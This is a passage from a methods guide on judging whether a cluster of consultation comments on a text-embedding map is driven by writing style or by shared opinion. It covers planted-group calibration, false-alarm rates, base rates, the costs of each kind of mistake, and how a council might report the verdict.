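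In the invented town, the analyst starts with the 500 residents outside D, so that the planted group can't merge with D. The analyst picks 100 of them at random, which gives the group roughly the same mix of opinions as the rest. A program cuts their comments to eight words and misspells one word in ten. The analyst then embeds and clusters all 500 comments again with the tool's own settings. If most of the 100 land in a cluster of their own, the analyst runs every check on it, using each resident's original vote. The right verdict is "stylistic", so a rule that returns it counts as a hit. If the 100 scatter, there is no cluster to judge, but the analyst has learned that this amount of style does not create one.

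The analyst repeats this with new random groups and with weaker changes, such as cutting comments to 15 or 30 words. The analyst should report hits separately for each strength of change, because a rule may detect nearly every group of eight-word comments but hardly any group of 15-word ones.

To measure false alarms, where a rule calls an opinion cluster stylistic, the analyst needs to plant groups of comments that share an opinion. The analyst could add one demand, such as a car park at the edge of town, to 100 comments with an ordinary mix of styles. Some groups should be harder, with the demand appearing only in short, misspelled comments, as might happen with comments from the outer estates, because a rule tested only on easy cases will seem better than it is.

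The erasure step needs testing too. *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses* (Melsted, 2025) compared eight methods for removing batch effects and found that only one did consistently well, while many of the others left measurable artefacts in the data. Rautenstrauch and Ohler simulated an "overcorrected" scenario in which the differences between cell types disappeared along with the batch effect. If erasing style often breaks up planted opinion groups in the town, the break-up of D is weak evidence that D is stylistic.

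The table shows what 200 planted style groups and 200 planted opinion groups might produce (the counts are invented). Each row adds a condition to the one above.

| A cluster counts as stylistic if | Style groups caught | Opinion groups wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| style predicts it better than 95% of neighbour groups | 184 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| and it dissolves when style is held constant | 172 of 200 | 50 of 200 |
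| and no opinion difference remains within style bands | 160 of 200 | 20 of 200 |

The full rule catches 80 per cent of stylistic clusters (its *sensitivity*) and leaves alone 90 per cent of other clusters (its *specificity*). With 200 groups of each kind, these figures are accurate to within about five percentage points. They apply only to the kinds of style that the analyst planted. A comment that a program cuts after eight words also differs from one that a person chose to write in eight words, since that person would probably put the main point first. To reduce this problem, the analyst could plant real short comments from residents whose votes are known.

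The analyst should choose the thresholds on half of the planted groups, score them on the other half, and write them down before applying them to D. An analyst who chooses a threshold after seeing the result can always make it fit, which is why White and colleagues recommend published protocols and analysis plans.

### False alarms across a whole map

A large consultation may have 20 clusters. Testing each of them for four features gives 80 tests, and at the 5 per cent level about four of these will be false alarms even if no feature is related to any cluster. The chance of at least one false alarm would be 98 per cent if the tests were independent, but they are not, because short comments also have extreme error rates. The expected number is still four, but the false alarms are more likely to occur together, so one cluster may stand out on three features at once by chance.

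The strictest common correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which gives 0.000625. Reaching that level requires comparing each cluster with about 1,600 random neighbour groups. With 1,000 groups, even a cluster that beats them all has a p-value of about 0.001. A simpler option is to test each cluster once with all four features in the same model, which reduces the expected number of false alarms to one. The individual features can then help describe the clusters that stand out.

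All of this assumes that the p-values come from a comparison with neighbour groups. Ordinary p-values would produce far more than four false alarms.

Rarity causes a further problem. Suppose that 10 per cent of clusters are stylistic and that the rule has the 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity from the calibration. Of 1,000 clusters, 100 are stylistic and the rule flags 80 of them. It also flags 90 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 170 flagged clusters, or 47 per cent, are therefore stylistic. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of clusters that are stylistic, $s$ the sensitivity and $t$ the specificity, the share of flags that are correct is

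$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-t)}$$

| Stylistic clusters | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 90% | 47% |
| 10% | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| 10% | 80% | 98% | 82% |
| 30% | 80% | 90% | 77% |

When stylistic clusters are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags much more than catching more of the stylistic clusters does. *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)* criticises Youden's index, a popular method of choosing thresholds, for ignoring this. The index adds sensitivity and specificity and subtracts 1, so it gives a threshold with 80 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity the same score as one with 90 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity. If 10 per cent of clusters are stylistic, 47 per cent of flags would be correct with the first threshold and 33 per cent with the second.

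Nobody knows what share of clusters in consultations are stylistic. Purely stylistic ones may be fairly uncommon, because people who write differently often say different things as well. In the school essays that Kunievsky and Pertusi studied, better-off students used a more varied vocabulary, and their essays also occupied different regions of a map of text embeddings. Those regions might partly reflect style too, which is the same difficulty as with D. The share is probably higher on maps of very short comments, and higher still among clusters that an analyst already has good reason to suspect.

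### The cost of each mistake

If the analyst calls D stylistic and is wrong, the council loses sight of a minority view. If the analyst leaves D on the map and it is stylistic, the council responds to a group that doesn't exist. Let $C_v$ be the cost of erasing a real view, $C_g$ the cost of reporting a false group, and $p$ the probability that D is stylistic. Calling it stylistic is the less costly choice only if

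$$p>\frac{C_v}{C_v+C_g}$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, $p$ must exceed 50 per cent, so a flag that is right 47 per cent of the time is not enough. If erasing a view is four times as bad, $p$ must exceed 80 per cent.

There is a good case for treating erasure as worse. People who write short, misspelled comments are often people consultations already struggle to reach, and they are unlikely to find out that an analyst removed their group. A council that wrongly sees a group of "frustrated residents" can correct the mistake by reading the comments. But leaving D as it is can harm the same people, because the map then undercounts support for the positions they share with other clusters.

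The harm done by wrongly calling a cluster stylistic also depends on what the council does next. Deleting 100 comments by mistake would be very harmful. If the council instead counts each resident under the position they took, a mistake loses only what was distinctive about the group, such as a demand for buses that a yes-or-no vote does not record, so the council can act with less certainty.

### From three findings to a verdict

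The table below combines the three main findings into a verdict. It is an illustration made for this reference and nobody has validated it.

| Does style predict membership beyond the baselines? | Does the cluster dissolve when style is held constant? | Does an opinion difference remain within style bands? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Stylistic |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Mixed |
| Yes or no | No | Yes | Opinion-based |
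| Yes or no | No | No | Undetermined |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Undetermined |
| Any answer unclear | | | Undetermined |

If a cluster survives but does not differ in opinion from the others, it may reflect a writing habit that nobody measured or a reason that the vote did not capture. When a cluster disappears even though style does not predict who is in it, the cluster was probably unstable or the style features were measured too poorly.

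The analyst should decide in advance how large a difference would matter to the council, say ten percentage points, and answer "no" in the opinion column only if the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. A difference that merely isn't significant doesn't justify a "no". The same rule applies to people's votes and to the reasons they give.

On the invented map, style predicts D better than it predicts 95 per cent of neighbour groups, and D dissolves when the analyst erases style but not random directions. If D's members are 26 points more opposed to the closure than outsiders who write like them, the verdict is "mixed". If they vote exactly like those outsiders, the verdict is "undetermined", because the interval runs from −12 to 12 points and a difference of 11 points is still possible. With the same percentages, the consultation would need about 920 participants instead of 600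 for the interval to fit between −10 and 10 points.

The table gives the wrong answer when a way of writing signals an opinion. The cluster of opponents who write "klosure", for example, would count as stylistic even though its members are unanimous. Before calling a cluster stylistic, the analyst should check how opinions are divided among everyone who writes in its style. If nearly all of them are on one side, the cluster belongs on the map as an opinion group.

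### What to publish and do

Whatever the verdict, the published report should state how many clusters and features the analyst tested, when the analyst fixed the thresholds, and how the rule performed on planted groups. It should give D's AUC next to the typical AUC of neighbour groups, without a label such as "excellent", and give the opinion difference with its interval. It should also state how many models the analyst fitted, as White and colleagues ask researchers to do.

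If a cluster is stylistic, the council should remove it from the map but keep its comments. It should count each member under the position they took and update the other groups' totals. The council might write in its report: "The software grouped 100 short comments. The residents who wrote them did not share a distinct view, so we counted 54 against the closure and 46 for it." It should not describe these residents as poor writers.

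A mixed cluster stays on the map, under a name that describes its opinion. Its size needs a warning, because writing style partly determined who was in it. If the group's demand is a car park at the edge of town, the council should count everyone who asked for one, including people in A, B and C who asked in long, well-spelled comments, and leave out members of D who didn't ask for one.

A cluster based on opinion also stays on the map, even if its members write alike. The analyst should still check its label, because calling a group that demands buses "frustrated residents" would hide the demand as effectively as deleting the group.

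If the verdict is undetermined, the council could show D as a set of comments whose common view is unknown, print a random sample of them, and avoid basing a decision on the group's existence or size. The best follow-up is to ask D's members, and a similar number of outsiders who write like them, one or two closed questions about the closure and their reasons. If the council has no contact details, it can add those questions to the next consultation form. They take a few seconds to answer and measure opinion without depending on spelling.
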